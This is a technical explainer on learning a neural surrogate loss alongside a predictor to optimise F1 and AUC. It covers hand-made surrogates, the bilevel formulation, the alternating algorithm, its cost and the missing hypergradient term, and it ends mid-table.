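# Learning a surrogate loss jointly with the predictor: bilevel optimisation and the conflict between its two objectives

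## Why can a model not be trained directly on F1 or AUC?

Many common performance measures, including the F1 score and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), provide no useful gradient for training a model. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that stands in for the measure. Researchers have mostly designed surrogates by hand, one for each measure. *Learning Surrogate Losses* (Grabocka, Scholz and Schmidt-Thieme, 2019) instead fits a small neural network to the measure and trains the model against that network at the same time. One optimisation brings the network's output close to the measure while the other adjusts the model to lower that output, and the two can conflict.

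### Predictors, losses and gradients

The predictor is the model in training. It has parameters $\alpha$ and turns an input $x$ into a score $\hat{y}(x;\alpha)$, for instance a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a card payment is to be fraudulent. A loss $\ell$ compares the scores with the correct labels $y$ and returns a single number, lower for better predictions. Gradient descent brings that number down in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

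$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta\,\nabla_\alpha\, \ell\big(y, \hat{y}(x;\alpha)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient comes from the chain rule, which multiplies the effect of each score on the loss by the effect of the parameters on that score:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat{y}_i}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{y}_i}{\partial \alpha}.$$

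Gradient descent requires every part of the model and the loss function to be differentiable (Patel, 2023, *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions*). Each step normally uses a mini-batch, a small sample of the training data, because calculating the gradient on all the data every time would take too much computation.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

The most familiar measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of examples it gets right, but accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. In CC-Fraud, one of the datasets Grabocka and colleagues use, only 0.15% of examples are positive, so a predictor that labels everything negative is 99.85% accurate but finds no fraud.

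F1 scores that predictor at zero. To compute it, one first picks a threshold and treats every example that scores at or above it as a positive prediction. Counting then gives the true positives ($tp$), the false positives ($fp$) and the false negatives ($fn$, positives that the predictor missed). Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, give the standard definitions:

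$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp+fp}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{tp}{tp+fn}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp+fp+fn}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. True negatives do not appear in it, so a large number of easy negatives cannot inflate the score.

AUC needs no threshold. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold sweeps through all its values, and AUC is the area beneath the curve. Yang and Ying (2022), in *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI*, derive an equivalent form that is easier to use. AUC is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score:

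$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in \text{pos}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{neg}} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i > \hat{y}_j].$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The true loss, which we want to minimise, is $1-F_1$ or $1-\text{AUC}$.

### A staircase has no slope

A predictor scores two positive examples 0.8 and 0.4, and three negative examples 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Five of the six positive–negative pairs are in the right order (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUC is 5/6. A threshold of 0.5 gives one true positive, one false negative and one false positive, so F1 is $2/(2+1+1) = 0.5$.

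If a training step raises the lower positive from 0.4 to 0.45, the model has improved, but neither metric changes because the example is still below the threshold and below the negative at 0.6. If the step raises it to 0.61 instead, AUC becomes 1 and F1 becomes $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. All of the change in F1 happens when the score reaches 0.5, and all of the change in AUC happens when it passes 0.6.

Both true losses are thus step functions of the scores. The derivative $\partial\ell/\partial\hat{y}_i$ does not exist at the jumps and is zero for every example on the flat stretches. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is then also zero, so gradient descent on $1-F_1$ would not train the predictor at all, however bad it was at the start. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) names top-k accuracy and the ranking measure NDCG among the other metrics that are discrete in the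 same way. Evolutionary search and similar methods do not need gradients, but Grabocka and colleagues dismiss them as too slow to be practical.

### Metrics that belong to a set

Smoothing the steps would not remove every difficulty, because F1 is not an average over examples. Accuracy is, so the mean accuracy of equal-sized batches is the accuracy on all the data. Likewise, if a smooth loss is an average over examples, a batch's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. *Online and Stochastic Gradient Methods for Non-decomposable Loss Functions* (Kar, Narasimhan and Jain, 2014) calls a loss non-decomposable if its value on a set cannot be written as a sum of losses on the set's members, and gives F1's family as an example.

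A training procedure that improves F1 batch by batch is improving a different quantity from F1 on the dataset, because the mean of the batch scores can differ from the score on the pooled data. Suppose one batch has a single true positive and no errors, so its F1 is 1, and another has one true positive, four false positives and four false negatives, so its F1 is $2/(2+8) = 0.2$. The mean is 0.6, but pooling the batches gives $tp=2$, $fp=4$ and $fn=4$, and an F1 of $4/12$, or 0.33. The mean is higher because it gives the batch with no errors the same weight as the batch with eight.

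The prediction that maximises expected F1 for one example depends on the other examples in the batch, which a per-example loss with fixed weights cannot capture. Lipton and colleagues show that, when scores are accurate probabilities, the optimal threshold is half the best F1 attainable on that batch. An example with probability 0.1 should be predicted positive if it is the likeliest in its batch. If it is instead batched with a large number of examples at 0.5, the threshold rises to about 1/3 and it should be predicted negative.

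The problem is milder for AUC. Like F1, AUC is not an average over examples. A batch with a positive at 0.9 and a negative at 0.8 has an AUC of 1, as does a batch with a positive at 0.3 and a negative at 0.2, but the pooled AUC is 3/4 because the positive at 0.3 scores below the negative at 0.8. But AUC is an average over pairs of a positive and a negative, as Kar and colleagues point out, so the gradient of a smooth pairwise loss on a batch of freshly drawn positives and negatives is correct on average. The same approach does not work for F1, because F1 is a ratio of counts.

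### Surrogates made by hand

The oldest remedy is to minimise something smooth that tends to fall when the true loss falls. For the error rate (one minus accuracy) the usual choice is cross-entropy. With $p_i$ for a score that lies between 0 and 1,

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

Cross-entropy has a useful gradient everywhere, and raising the positive example's score from 0.4 to 0.45 lowers it immediately. But it does not take the metric into account. Lee, Yang and Yoo (2021), in *A Surrogate Loss Function for Optimization of Fβ Score in Binary Classification*, object that it has no direct relation to scores of the F1 type. Patel shows the mismatch in text recognition, where the metric is edit distance, the number of single-character corrections needed. One model reads a word perfectly, so the edit distance is zero, but the cross-entropy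 is still positive and training continues to reduce it. Two other readings have the same edit distance but very different cross-entropies.

A change that improves cross-entropy can also make a metric worse. In the five-score example, lowering the negative at 0.6 to 0.4 and the positive at 0.4 to 0.28 improves cross-entropy slightly, from 0.504 to 0.494, and raises F1 from 0.5 to 0.67, but it reduces AUC from 5/6 to 4/6. When two metrics disagree like this, a single surrogate cannot follow both.

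For AUC the natural move is to keep the sum over pairs and replace the step inside it. Write $m = \hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_j$ for the margin by which a positive outscores a negative. Two common replacements for the true penalty, which is 1 when $m \le 0$ and 0 otherwise, are

$$\phi_{\text{sigmoid}}(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m/\tau}}, \qquad \phi_{\text{hinge}}(m) = \max(0,\,1-m),$$

each averaged over all positive–negative pairs. The sigmoid is a smoothed step, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how smooth. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), which smooths a related ranking metric in this way, states the trade-off: a smaller $\tau$ brings the surrogate closer to the exact metric and widens the region where its gradient vanishes. The five scores make the point in numbers. At $\tau = 0.1$ the average sigmoid penalty is 0.22, against a true loss of 0.167, and the misordered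 pair has a slope of about 1.05. At $\tau = 0.01$ the penalty matches the true loss to four decimal places, and the slope on that pair has collapsed to about $2\times10^{-7}$. The better copy of the staircase is nearly as useless for training as the staircase.

The hinge does not flatten out for badly misordered pairs, but it loses track of which pairs are wrong. In the example all six margins are below 1, so every pair counts equally, including the five that are already in order. The average hinge loss then equals 1 minus the gap between the mean positive score and the mean negative score. Raising the safe positive from 0.8 to 0.85 lowers it exactly as much as raising the one that causes the error. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, analyse this case in general and prefer the squared hinge, $\max(0,1-m)^2$, whose pull grows with the size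 of the violation: here it gives the misordered pair four times the weight of the widest correct one. They also warn that a loss built to match AUC can still stall, in regions where severe ranking errors remain common but their gradients cancel or nearly vanish. (Guarantees are another matter again: Yang and Ying list the squared hinge, but not the plain hinge, among losses whose minimisation on unlimited data also optimises AUC.)

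For F1, the usual trick is to let examples count fractionally. A positive that scores 0.4 contributes 0.4 of a true positive and 0.6 of a false negative:

$$\widetilde{tp} = \sum_i p_i y_i, \quad \widetilde{fp} = \sum_i p_i(1-y_i), \quad \widetilde{fn} = \sum_i (1-p_i)y_i, \quad \ell_{\text{soft}} = 1 - \frac{2\,\widetilde{tp}}{2\,\widetilde{tp}+\widetilde{fp}+\widetilde{fn}}.$$

Soft F1 has no threshold, so its counts can differ from those of the thresholded predictions. Ten negatives that each score 0.1 add up to one soft false positive, although a threshold of 0.5 would produce none. Soft F1 also differs from the expected F1 if each score is treated as the probability of a positive prediction. A lone positive with a score of 0.5 would then have an F1 of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5, but the soft formula gives 0.67. *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports* (2026)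 cautions, about its own soft counts, that a ratio of expected counts is not the expected ratio.

In *sigmoidF1*, Bénédict, Koops and colleagues (2021) push the scores towards 0 and 1 before counting, using a sigmoid of adjustable slope. This brings back the trade-off over steepness. In *AnyLoss*, Han, Moniz and Chawla (2024) trained the same model with four slopes. At 1 it learned poorly, and at 5 and then 10 it learned faster and reached a lower loss. At 100 learning stopped abruptly because the computer rounded the sharpened scores to exactly 0 or 1, where the derivative is zero. They chose 73, the largest whole number that avoided this in their tests. Soft F1 is still a ratio over a set, so sharpening the scores does not solve the batch problem. Bénédict and colleagues write that ideally the whole training set would form one batch, but they used batches of 256 in their experiments.

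The table shows the five-score example as the lower positive's score increases and the other four scores stay fixed. The sigmoid column uses $\tau = 0.1$.

| Score of the lower positive | 1 − AUC | 1 − F1 | Cross-entropy | Pairwise sigmoid | Pairwise hinge | 1 − soft F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.221 | 0.733 | 0.429 |
| 0.45 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.480 | 0.193 | 0.708 | 0.412 |
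| 0.55 | 0.167 | 0.2 | 0.440 | 0.139 | 0.658 | 0.379 |
| 0.61 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.419 | 0.109 | 0.628 | 0.361 |

All four surrogates decrease at every row, so they can be used to train a predictor, but none of them equals the metric it replaces.

Each of these formulas took someone effort to work out, and Grabocka and colleagues give that as the reason to learn the surrogate instead. The Jaccard index, which they claim methods that smooth the counts cannot handle, is a weak example because Lipton and colleagues write it as $tp/(tp+fp+fn)$, and soft counts fit into that formula. Edit distance is a better example because a program usually computes it by a step-by-step search over possible corrections, and there is no short formula to soften.

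### Problems inside problems

A learned surrogate has to match the metric on the predictions that the predictor currently makes, and the predictor changes as it trains on the surrogate. The mathematical form for such an arrangement is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution of another:

$$\min_{u}\; F\big(u, v^*(u)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad v^*(u) \in \arg\min_{v}\; G(u, v).$$

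The outer (or upper) level chooses $u$. For each choice, the inner (or lower) level finds the $v$ that minimises its own objective $G$, and $F$ has a value only once that $v$ is found. Bilevel optimisation grew out of Stackelberg's games between a leader and a follower. One application in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) is road tolls, where an authority sets prices and travellers then pick their routes.

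Suppose 100 drivers value the time saved by a toll road at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 10 euros. Each driver solves an inner problem by paying if the saving is worth more than the toll. At a toll of $t$ euros, $100-10t$ drivers pay, so the road authority's outer problem is to maximise its revenue, $t(100-10t)$. The best toll is 5 euros, which raises 250 euros from 50 drivers. If the authority assumed those 50 drivers would keep paying, it would expect 300 euros from a toll of 6 euros, but it would collect only 240 because ten of them would leave. To solve the outer problem correctly, it has to account for how the drivers' decisions change with the toll.

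Choosing hyperparameters, settings such as the strength of a penalty on large parameters, is a standard bilevel problem in machine learning. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) describes an inner level that trains a model under a given setting and an outer level that compares settings by the trained model's error on held-out data. If the inner problem has several equally good solutions, $F$ may differ between them, so the formulation is incomplete until we specify which one to use. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that optimistic and pessimistic conventions for this choice give different problems.

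Grabocka and colleagues put the predictor's parameters $\alpha$ at the outer level and the surrogate network's parameters $\beta$ at the inner level, so each change to the predictor requires a new best-fitting surrogate.

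## How is a surrogate loss learned alongside the predictor?

Finding the best-fitting surrogate after every small change to the predictor would be very slow, so Grabocka and colleagues keep one surrogate network throughout training and alternate between a few steps on the predictor and a few on the surrogate. *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning* (2022), which presents a later method of the same family, credits them with being the first to learn surrogate losses by approximating metrics with a neural network. *MetricGAN* (2019), published in the same year as Grabocka and colleagues' method, uses a similar scheme for speech. One network learns to predict a speech-quality score while another alters the sound to raise the predicted score.

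### A loss computed from a set

The surrogate takes the labels and scores of a whole batch and returns one number. F1 and AUC don't depend on the order of the examples in a batch, so the surrogate's output shouldn't either. An ordinary network with 200 inputs, one for each label and score in a batch of 100, has separate weights for each position, so it could return different losses for the same batch in two different orders. Its gradient could also push the scores of two examples in different directions even when they have the same label and score.

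Grabocka and colleagues rule this out by the form of the network:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{g(y_1,\hat{y}_1) + \dots + g(y_N,\hat{y}_N)}{N}, \qquad \hat{\ell}(y,\hat{y};\beta) = h(\bar{g}).$$

The network $g$ takes the label and score of a single example and returns $Q$ numbers, called features. Averaging each feature over the $N$ examples makes the result independent of their order, and a second network $h$ turns the $Q$ averages into a loss. The parameters $\beta$ are the weights of both networks. In the experiments, $g$ has two layers of 30 neurons, so $Q = 30$, and $h$ has layers of 10, 10 and 1. Together they have about 1,450 parameters, which is very few for neural networks. The design follows *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017), which sums the features instead of averaging them. With a fixed batch size, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which the weights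 of $h$ can offset.

The averages can do the work of the counts behind F1. Suppose $g$ returned three features, each equal to 1 or 0, that mark true positives, false positives and false negatives. With a threshold of 0.5, the five-score example from the previous section gives:

| Label | Score | True positive | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
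| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If $h$ computes $1 - 2a/(2a+b+c)$ from the three averages, the result is $1 - 0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, which is exactly the true loss $1-F_1$. Dividing the counts by $N$ doesn't change the result because F1 is a ratio. Soft F1 has the same structure but uses fractions instead of ones and zeros, so this hand-made formula corresponds to one of the many choices of $g$ and $h$ that training can reach.

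A trained $g$ will be less tidy than this. It is continuous, so it can only approximate the jump at the threshold, and nothing in training ties a given feature to a given count. Grabocka and colleagues mention false positives and false negatives only as examples of what the features might come to represent. In *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates*, Jiang, Adigun and colleagues (2020) instead choose a few averages by hand, such as the mean hinge losses on the positives and on the negatives, and estimate only how the metric changes with them.

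The set form also lets the treatment of one example depend on the rest of its batch, as F1 requires. The gradient that reaches the score of example $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{\ell}}{\partial \hat{y}_i} = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla h(\bar{g})\cdot\frac{\partial g(y_i,\hat{y}_i)}{\partial \hat{y}_i}.$$

The last factor depends only on the individual example, but $\nabla h(\bar{g})$ depends on the whole batch. It sets the weight of each kind of error, so a missed positive can count more in one batch than in another.

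AUC is harder for the network to compute, because it compares examples in pairs while $g$ processes them one at a time. One solution is for the features to form a histogram, recording the share of positives and the share of negatives in each of 15 score ranges. From these, $h$ could compute how often a positive falls in a higher range than a negative. But $h$ could not determine which of two examples in the same range scored higher, such as the positive at 0.4 and the negative at 0.3 if each range were 0.25 wide. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the general problem with cooking. A function applied to one ingredient at a time cannot detect that garlic and vanilla clash, so the second network has to recover the clash from the pooled features.

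Grabocka and colleagues write that, with enough capacity in $g$ and $h$, this form can approximate any loss that ignores order, and they cite Zaheer and colleagues for the proof. That proof covers sets whose members come from a countable collection. For real numbers, such as scores, Zaheer and colleagues could prove the result only for sets of a fixed size, and *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) still states it with that restriction. Batches of 100 meet this condition, but the network in the experiments has too few features for the general guarantee. Wagstaff and colleagues prove that a guarantee for every continuous function of $M$ numbers requires at least $M$ features. With 30 features and 100 scores, the best continuous $g$ and $h$ have a worst-case error no smaller than that of a constant for some functions. Strictly, the guarantee also excludes F1 and AUC, which are discontinuous.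 The shortage of features matters less than it might seem, because many functions need far fewer than the worst case, and F1 needs only three.

### The two objectives

The prediction objective lowers the surrogate's value by changing the predictor. The fitting objective brings the surrogate's value close to the true loss by changing the surrogate:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat{\ell}\big(y,\hat{y}(x;\alpha);\beta\big)\Big],$$

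$$\beta^* = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\ell\big(y,\hat{y}(x;\alpha)\big) - \hat{\ell}\big(y,\hat{y}(x;\alpha);\beta\big)\big|\,\Big].$$

Both expectations are over batches from the training data. The distance in the second line is the L1 norm, which for two numbers is their absolute difference. Its gradient with respect to $\beta$ is $\nabla_\beta\hat{\ell}$ when the surrogate's value is above the true loss and $-\nabla_\beta\hat{\ell}$ when it is below. The true loss affects the gradient only through this comparison, so we don't need its derivative or even a formula for it, only a program that returns its value for each batch.

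The predictor uses only the slope of the surrogate with respect to the scores, but neither line contains a term for that slope, so a useful slope has to come from the fit. Even with $\alpha$ fixed, scores and true loss vary between batches, and a smooth function fitted to many batches has to increase from those with low true loss to those with high true loss.

### One round of training

Grabocka and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 1. Each round has $K_\alpha = 3$ steps for the predictor, then $K_\beta = 10$ steps for the surrogate.

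During the predictor's three steps, $\beta$ stays fixed. The program draws a batch of 100 examples, the predictor scores them, and the surrogate turns the labels and scores into a loss. Backpropagation then carries the gradient back through $h$ and $g$ to each score, and from the scores to the predictor's weights:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta_\alpha \nabla_\alpha\, \hat{\ell}\big(y,\hat{y}(x;\alpha);\beta\big).$$

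Two more batches follow. The true loss plays no part in any of these steps.

Then $\alpha$ stays fixed while the surrogate catches up with the predictor's new scores. On a fresh batch, ordinary code computes the true loss and the surrogate computes its estimate. If the true loss is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.43, the gap is 0.07, and the step moves $\beta$ in the direction that raises the estimate for that batch:

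$$\beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta_\beta \nabla_\beta\, \big|\,\ell\big(y,\hat{y}(x;\alpha)\big) - \hat{\ell}\big(y,\hat{y}(x;\alpha);\beta\big)\big|.$$

The next round begins after ten such steps, so each round uses 13 batches, or 1,300 examples. Both learning rates start at $10^{-5}$. The experiments ran for 300,000 iterations. If an iteration is one full round, the predictor took 900,000 steps and the surrogate took three million.

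Each batch holds 50 positives and 50 negatives, whatever their shares in the data. Some such rule is hard to avoid with rare classes. In CC-Fraud, where 0.15% of examples are positive, only about one in seven random batches of 100 would contain a positive, and AUC is undefined without one. But balancing changes the F1 that the surrogate imitates. A predictor that finds 80% of frauds and raises a false alarm on 1% of legitimate payments has an F1 of about 0.88 on a balanced batch, but only about 0.19 on data with 0.15% positives, because false alarms there greatly outnumber frauds. Grabocka and colleagues choose the threshold for each dataset and loss by cross-validation, which can correct part of the mismatch afterwards. AUC avoids this problem because the share of correctly ordered pairs does not depend on how common each class is.

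### Clipping the gradients

A surrogate that closely approximates a stepwise loss must be steep at the steps. Grabocka and colleagues therefore clip the gradients at a norm of $10^{-5}$, shrinking any longer gradient vector to that length while keeping its direction. They say clipping is necessary because of the learned surrogate's "steep curvature", which they attribute to its approximating a stepwise true loss. The learned surrogate thus has the same trade-off over steepness as hand-made sigmoids.

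A clipping limit of $10^{-5}$ is very low. Under the plain update rule with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, each step would move the parameters by at most $10^{-10}$, and 900,000 steps would move them by less than $10^{-4}$ in total. Training worked because the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Shrinking all the gradients by the same factor then makes little difference. Combined with Adam, clipping probably gives every batch a gradient of the same length, so that a batch on a steep part of the surrogate counts for no more than the rest.

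Clipping leaves the surrogate as steep as before. In *Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics via Knowledge-Guided Learning*, Quarenghi, Cotsakis and Beucler (2026) directly limit the steepness of a learned surrogate for the shapes of rainfall areas by capping how fast the network's output can change with its input. The cap keeps training stable, but they find that it over-smooths the gradients.

### Universal, from scratch or refined

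Grabocka and colleagues compare three ways to obtain the surrogate. The universal surrogate is trained only on artificial data. For each batch, a program draws every label by a fair coin flip and every score from a standard normal distribution, and the surrogate learns to match the true loss on that batch. It is then frozen while the predictor trains against it. This approach is attractive because one surrogate per metric could be reused for every dataset.

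The artificial batches are the weakness, because their labels and scores are drawn independently and so look like the output of a predictor that guesses. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the AUC of an artificial batch averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a batch with an AUC of 0.9 essentially never appears during fitting, although a good predictor produces batches like that all the time. Grabocka and colleagues describe the difficulty as choosing the mean, the spread and the share of positives to match a particular dataset, and they conclude that smoothing the entire true loss is worse than smoothing only the regions that a dataset reaches. Their results mostly support this, but the universal surrogate was competitive on AUC, so the mismatch between artificial and real batches cannot fully explain its weaker results elsewhere.

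A model trained against a frozen surrogate can also find outputs that exploit the surrogate's errors. *MetricGAN+* (2021) reports that the estimated speech quality scores then rise while the true scores fall, and gives this as the reason for updating the surrogate and the model in turn.

The other two variants use Algorithm 1 and differ only in the surrogate's initial weights. The from-scratch variant starts with random weights, and because each round updates the predictor first, the first three predictor steps reduce a function unrelated to the metric. The refined variant avoids this by starting from the universal surrogate. Grabocka and colleagues recommend it because it speeds up early training, which they illustrate with the IJCNN dataset. By the end of training, the two variants are usually close.

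### An example with one parameter

To illustrate the mechanism, Grabocka and colleagues train a one-parameter predictor on data with one feature. The predictor is $\hat{y} = \alpha x - 1$, starting at $\alpha = 0.3$, and the true loss is the misclassification rate. If scores of zero or more count as positive, the predictor labels an example positive when $x \ge 1/\alpha$. This cut-off starts at about 3.33, and raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 would lower it to 2. The true loss changes only when the cut-off passes an example, so it is a step function of $\alpha$.

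Three plots show the progress of training, each with the true loss and the surrogate over the whole range of $\alpha$ and a dashed line at the current value. The two curves agree near the dashed line and differ further away. As $\alpha$ moves towards the surrogate's minimum, the region of agreement moves with it, and $\alpha$ ends close to the value with the lowest true loss.

This pattern arises because every surrogate step uses scores that the predictor produces at the current $\alpha$, so the surrogate can differ from the true loss at other values. Its minimum may well lie at a value of $\alpha$ where it has never been compared with the true loss. The predictor can still use the surrogate as a guide because it takes only three short steps before the next correction. The example has one parameter, so the predictor can move in only two directions. A predictor for the A9A dataset, which has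 123 features, has more than 15,000 parameters and many more ways to leave the region where the surrogate is accurate. The example is therefore more useful for explaining the method than as evidence that it works.

### Why its authors call the objectives "rivaling"

Grabocka and colleagues describe the two objectives, taken separately, as "interdependent and rivaling". The predictor is accurate only if the surrogate closely approximates the true loss at its minima. But the surrogate approximates the true loss only around the predictor's current outputs, because it takes those outputs, which depend on $\alpha$, as its inputs. Early in training, the surrogate is therefore reliable around the current outputs but not around those the predictor should eventually produce.

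One proposed approach is to optimise the surrogate and the predictor together, so that each correction to the surrogate comes before the predictor has moved far. The convergence theorem cited in support allows the number of surrogate steps per round to grow without limit.

### The cost of a round

With $Q_\alpha$ parameters in the predictor and $Q_\beta$ in the surrogate, Grabocka and colleagues put the cost of a round in proportion to

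$$K_\alpha\,(Q_\alpha + Q_\beta) + K_\beta\, Q_\beta,$$

against $K_\alpha Q_\alpha$ for the same number of predictor steps on cross-entropy. Each predictor step has to backpropagate through the surrogate as well, and the surrogate's own ten steps come on top. For Susy, their largest dataset, the predictor has 18 inputs and about 5,300 parameters. The formula then gives roughly 34,600 units per round against 15,800, or 2.2 times the cost. For A9A, with its larger predictor, the ratio falls to 1.4.

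The formula omits the predictor's forward passes during the surrogate steps, so it wrongly suggests that the extra compute becomes negligible for large predictors. Each of the ten surrogate steps uses a fresh batch, which the predictor has to score first. A round therefore takes 13 forward passes through the predictor, compared with three for cross-entropy. Assuming, as is usual, that a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass, the ten extra passes alone roughly double the compute per round, however large the predictor is. Computing the true loss on each batch takes additional time, which could be substantial for a slow metric.

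On Susy, which has four million training examples, the method took about 28 hours on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card, or a third of a second per round if 300,000 iterations means 300,000 rounds. Cross-entropy took 69 hours on 20 ordinary processors, but Grabocka and colleagues warn that the times can't be compared directly because the hardware differs. *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning* argues that the whole approach of training the loss and the predictor in turn is noticeably less efficient than training with an ordinary loss, and less general.

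## Does the alternating algorithm solve a bilevel problem?

Grabocka and colleagues present their alternating procedure as a method for a standard bilevel problem. Let $\hat{\ell}(\alpha,\beta)$ be the surrogate's average value over the training batches and $\ell(\alpha)$ the average true loss. Let $\mathcal{L}(\alpha,\beta)$ be the fitting objective. The problem they state is

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \hat{\ell}\big(\alpha,\beta^*(\alpha)\big), \qquad \beta^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \mathcal{L}(\alpha,\beta).$$

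The bilevel problem depends on the surrogate's value after a complete refit. The alternating algorithm does not solve this problem, which is fortunate because the problem has almost no usable gradient when the surrogate fits well.

### An exact fit brings the staircase back

The argument for this does not appear in Grabocka and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their equations in two lines. Suppose the surrogate network is so flexible that, for every $\alpha$, some $\beta$ reproduces the true loss on every training batch. Then $\mathcal{L}(\alpha,\beta^*(\alpha)) = 0$ and the outer objective, which we can call $F$, is

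$$F(\alpha) = \hat{\ell}\big(\alpha,\beta^*(\alpha)\big) = \ell(\alpha).$$

The outer objective is the true loss itself. On a finite training set it is a step function of $\alpha$, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the problem that the surrogate was supposed to remove is back. (Over an unlimited population the steps would blur into a slope, but the gradient on any single batch would still be zero.)

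An imperfect fit does not change this much. If the best fit leaves an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ at every $\alpha$, then $|F(\alpha)-\ell(\alpha)| \le \varepsilon$, so $F$ can change by at most $2\varepsilon$ across a flat stretch of the true loss. Any slope there comes entirely from the surrogate's error, so descending it leads towards predictors whose loss the best-fitting surrogate underestimates.

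A small example shows how an algorithm can still make progress. Take a batch with one positive example, and a predictor whose only parameter $\alpha$ is that example's score. With a threshold of 0.5, the true loss $\ell(\alpha)$ is 1 when $\alpha < 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. Let the surrogate be $\beta - \alpha$, where $\beta$ is an adjustable number. The best fit, $\beta^*(\alpha) = \ell(\alpha) + \alpha$, is exact for every $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the fitted $\beta$ is 1.3 and the surrogate is 1. If $\beta$ stays at 1.3, raising the score to 0.4 lowers the surrogate to 0.9, so gradient descent moves the score in the right direction. But refitting at 0.4 raises $\beta$ to 1.4 and returns the surrogate to 1. The score rises only because each step comes before the refit that would cancel the decrease in the surrogate.

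The surrogate $\beta + \alpha$ also fits exactly, but it would push the score down, away from the threshold. An exact fit to a single batch therefore does not constrain the slope. Real training constrains it more, because many batches with different scores must share one $\beta$.

### The term the algorithm leaves out

The derivative of the outer objective, the hypergradient, has two parts:

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \underbrace{\nabla_\alpha \hat{\ell}(\alpha,\beta^*)}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\beta^*}{d\alpha}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\beta \hat{\ell}(\alpha,\beta^*)}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

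The direct term measures how the surrogate's value changes with the predictor while $\beta$ stays fixed, and the indirect term measures the change that comes from the best-fitting $\beta$ moving. They are $-1$ and $+1$ in the one-score case. If the fit is exact, they cancel for any surrogate network wherever both exist, because their sum is the slope of the flat part of a step function, which is zero.

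Each predictor step in Algorithm 1 follows $\nabla_\alpha\hat{\ell}$ with $\beta$ frozen at its latest value. The step therefore uses only the direct term, which is why the algorithm can move where the true loss is flat.

Omitting the indirect term is harmless in many alternating schemes, because both levels minimise the same function. The gradient $\nabla_\beta$ of that function is zero at the inner solution, so the indirect term vanishes. Here the surrogate's parameters minimise the fitting error, not the surrogate's value, so $\nabla_\beta\hat{\ell}$ need not be zero. If the surrogate's last layer adds an adjustable constant to its output, as in most networks, the derivative of $\hat{\ell}$ with respect to that constant is always 1.

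Computing the indirect term would not be straightforward either. For a smooth inner objective whose matrix of second derivatives is invertible, the standard formula is

$$\frac{d\beta^*}{d\alpha} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\beta\beta}\mathcal{L}\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\beta\alpha}\mathcal{L}.$$

The fitting objective is an absolute difference, which has a kink where the fit is perfect. It also contains the true loss, and derivatives with respect to $\alpha$ do not capture the jumps in that loss.

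### Mutual best responses

The toll road described earlier, where the best toll is 5 euros, shows the effect of dropping the indirect term. Suppose the authority repeatedly raises the toll a little, treating the current number of drivers as fixed, and then lets the drivers respond. At 5 euros the direct term is $+50$, for the 50 drivers who would each pay one euro more, and the indirect term is $-50$, for the revenue lost from drivers who would leave. An authority that uses only the direct term keeps raising the toll until it reaches 10 euros, where the road is empty and there is no revenue.

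At that point neither side can gain by changing its own choice while the other's stays the same. Game theorists call such a pair of mutual best responses a Nash equilibrium. The toll of 5 euros is a Stackelberg solution, in which a leader chooses first and takes the follower's reaction into account. A bilevel problem asks for a Stackelberg solution. Alternating updates that omit the indirect term can come to rest only at points that satisfy the Nash conditions, at least to first order:

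| | Condition on the predictor | Condition on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
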